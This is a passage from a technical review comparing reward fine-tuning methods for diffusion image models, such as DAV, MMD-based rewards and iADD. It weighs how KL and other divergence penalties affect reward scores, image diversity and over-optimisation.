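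The experiment compared two ways of assigning reward to intermediate steps when training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2. One credits each step with the reward still to come, and the other with the change in reward across that step. Diversity here is the average dissimilarity between images for the same prompt, as measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. The test used 100 prompts with 10 images each.

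| Model | HPS v2 | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.237 | 0.272 | 0.03 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.265 | 0.34 | 0.322 |
| Variance, reward to come | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.34 | 0.367 |
| Variance, change in reward | 0.282 | 0.262 | 0.50 | 0.292 |

The first variant looks better than GRPO, with a slightly higher reward and a 16% loss of diversity rather than 27%. The second gains the most reward but also loses the most diversity, 34%. Both variants use the same loss and the same divergence, yet one loses less diversity than GRPO and the other loses more. How rewards are assigned to individual steps can evidently matter as much as a change of divergence might. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that all of these methods are prone to over-optimisation.

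*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) alternates between searching for good images and training on them. During the search, the sampler draws several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner image. It predicts a finished picture from each, scores the predictions and keeps candidates with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score. If the reward is differentiable, its gradient can also guide the candidates. The training step raises the probability of the paths the search found. This is a forward KL fit, which Lee and colleagues chose because forward KL is reputed to cover modes.

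Each round's target is a reweighted version of the current model, so DAV, the basic method, has no lasting tie to the original. A variant, DAV-KL, adds a reverse KL penalty towards the pretrained model, which makes this one of the few direct tests of such a penalty. The reward was the aesthetics score, the base model was Stable Diffusion 1.5, and LPIPS measured diversity:

| Model | Aesthetics | Diversity | ImageReward |
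|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning without KL) | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS (search only, no training) | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

The penalty lowered the aesthetics score by 1.05 points and preserved 0.05 more diversity. Stopping DAV early might have done the same. Linear interpolation between the untrained model and the final DAV model gives a diversity of 0.58 at an aesthetics score of 6.99, which matches DAV-KL's result. Training may not follow a straight line, so the intermediate checkpoints would be needed to settle this. The penalty looks better on ImageReward, where the same interpolation predicts 0.93 but DAV-KL scored 1.13. The standard deviation also fell from 0.21 to 0.04.

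DAV beats DDPO on all three measures, but the forward KL fit may not be the reason, because DAV also searches for better images before it learns from them. Separating the two effects would require testing a version with the same search and a reverse KL fit. DAS, which only searches, kept all of the original diversity at a higher aesthetics score than DAV-KL. However, it has to repeat the search for every image, which DAV's training is meant to avoid.

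### Distances between sets of images

Passaro and colleagues supplement a squared velocity penalty with a distance between the sets of images that the two models produce. One choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average distances within and between the two sets. They convert it into an extra reward for each image. Up to a constant factor, that reward is

(average distance to the model's other images) − (average distance to the reference's images)

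An image gets a higher reward if it differs from the model's other images for the same prompt and resembles what the reference model would have generated. If all of the model's images for a prompt are identical, the first term is zero, and any change toward the reference model's images increases the reward. Training adds this reward to the advantage and doesn't need a gradient through the distance.

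The extra reward depends on the model's current output, so it changes during training. At the optimum, the density ratio is still exponential in the total reward, but the unknown model appears on both sides of the equation, which has no closed-form solution.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the MMD version reached a GenEval score of 0.95. It had 9% more diversity than a KL-tuned version of RAM and took 7% more training time. A version that rewards DreamSim diversity directly gained 17% on a text-rendering task, but it has no term that compares its images with the reference model's. The MMD result is more surprising because it relies on plain Euclidean distances between latents, and pixel-like distances usually measure variety poorly.

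The squared velocity penalty can also be understood as a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that images must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the path KL, this distance stays finite for a deterministic sampler. If both models start from the same noise, and the reference's velocity differs between any two inputs by at most L times the distance between them, then the finished images differ by at most e^L times the total difference in velocity along the trained model's path, which the penalty keeps small. The bound is loose, since e^L is already about 20 when L = 3. It also weights early and late steps equally, so a plain velocity penalty is closer to a Wasserstein bound than to an exact KL.

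The Wasserstein distance also differs from reverse KL in how it penalises new images. Reverse KL heavily penalises moving to an image that the reference model practically never makes, even if it looks almost the same as one that the model makes often. A Wasserstein penalty depends on how far apart the two images are. That distance has to reflect what people notice, or the penalty will be too weak to prevent small but ugly artefacts.

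### Training without a penalty

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) argues that a well-designed method needs no KL term. iADD starts by training only a few denoising steps, including early ones that affect the whole image, and adds more in stages. While sampling, it duplicates promising paths and abandons weak ones. It uses CLIPScore as the reward and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model.

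They then added KL penalties to several methods. "Rare success" is the percentage of images that pass a fixed CLIPScore threshold on the prompts the original model handles worst. The row without KL comes from a separate comparison on animals doing human activities, which used a different rule for choosing checkpoints.

| Method | CLIPScore | Inception Score | Rare success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 0.3582 | 1.2855 | 28.3 |
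| iADD with KL | 0.3800 | 1.3002 | 55.8 |
| iADD without KL | 0.3830 | 1.3035 | 78.3 |

Neupane and colleagues agree that the penalty reduced exploitation of the reward, but conclude that it held back performance. The first two columns give little support for this, because the differences are tiny and come from different protocols. The gap in rare success is large enough to take more seriously, and it is plausible because a penalty towards the reference discourages what the reference seldom does. But staying close to the reference need not be the obstacle in itself, since raising a success rate from 5% to 78% requires a KL divergence between the image distributions of only about 1.8. A penalty on paths may be much larger for the same improvement.

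The paper doesn't report the β used in the KL runs or a sweep over β values, so a weaker penalty might have kept most of the benefit. Its diversity measure, a version of the Inception Score, is also weak. It treats the coordinates of a CLIP vector as class probabilities and pools images from all prompts, so a model that drew one fixed picture per prompt could still score well. The human study compared iADD with DDPO, one other method and the untrained model, but not with any version that had a KL penalty.

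iADD also limits training. It trains small low-rank adapters for a few dozen rounds and leaves many denoising steps alone at first. Its success shows that other limits can replace a KL term over a short run on simple prompts. However, it took 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a CLIPScore that DDPO reached in 2.6.

The studies in which a penalty helped also have gaps. DPOK's evidence comes from one prompt, Flow-GRPO's comparison is confounded, and DiffusionNFT offers mostly visual examples. But all three found that, without a penalty, the reward looked fine while something it didn't measure got worse, such as colour, background or the match with the prompt. iADD's CLIPScore reward and CLIP-based diversity measure would miss much of that harm.

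*GARDO* (2025) applies the KL penalty selectively, using several reward models to estimate how uncertain the reward is, though training still maximises a single reward. The method learned as fast as training without KL and did better on scores it had not trained on. If this result holds up, much of the disadvantage of the KL penalty that Neupane and colleagues observed comes from applying it equally to every image.

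None of these experiments changes only f in a diffusion model that learns online. The closest is the GRPO comparison in autoregressive models, where the differences were small. The methods below differ in so many other ways that their results can't be used to rank the divergences.

| Method | Divergence | Measured from | Base model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK | Reverse KL on paths | Original model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Fewer oversaturated images than without KL, on one prompt |
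| Flow-GRPO | Reverse KL on paths | Original model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | KL lowers PickScore by 0.10 and raises ImageReward by 0.04 |
| DDRL | Forward KL | Real data or the original model's images | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium; video models | Beats Flow-GRPO by 22 points in votes on images, with slightly lower text accuracy |
| DiffusionNFT | No explicit divergence | Recent copy of the model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | High preference scores; fewer blank backgrounds after adding KL towards the initial model |
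| GeMPO | Several f-divergences | Previous policy | None for images | Tested on bandits, simulated robots and DNA only |
| Variance of log ratio | Reverse KL target, variance as the fit | Original model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Diversity falls by 16% or 34%, depending on how steps receive reward |
| DAV | Reverse KL target, forward KL as the fit | Current model | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetics rise from 5.40 to 8.04; diversity falls from 0.65 to 0.53 |
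| DAV-KL | The same, plus reverse KL | Current and original models | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetics reach 6.99; diversity falls to 0.58 |
| MMD reward | Squared velocity difference plus MMD | Original model | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 9% more diversity than a KL-tuned baseline |
| iADD | None | – | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 78% success on rare prompts, against 56% with KL under another protocol |
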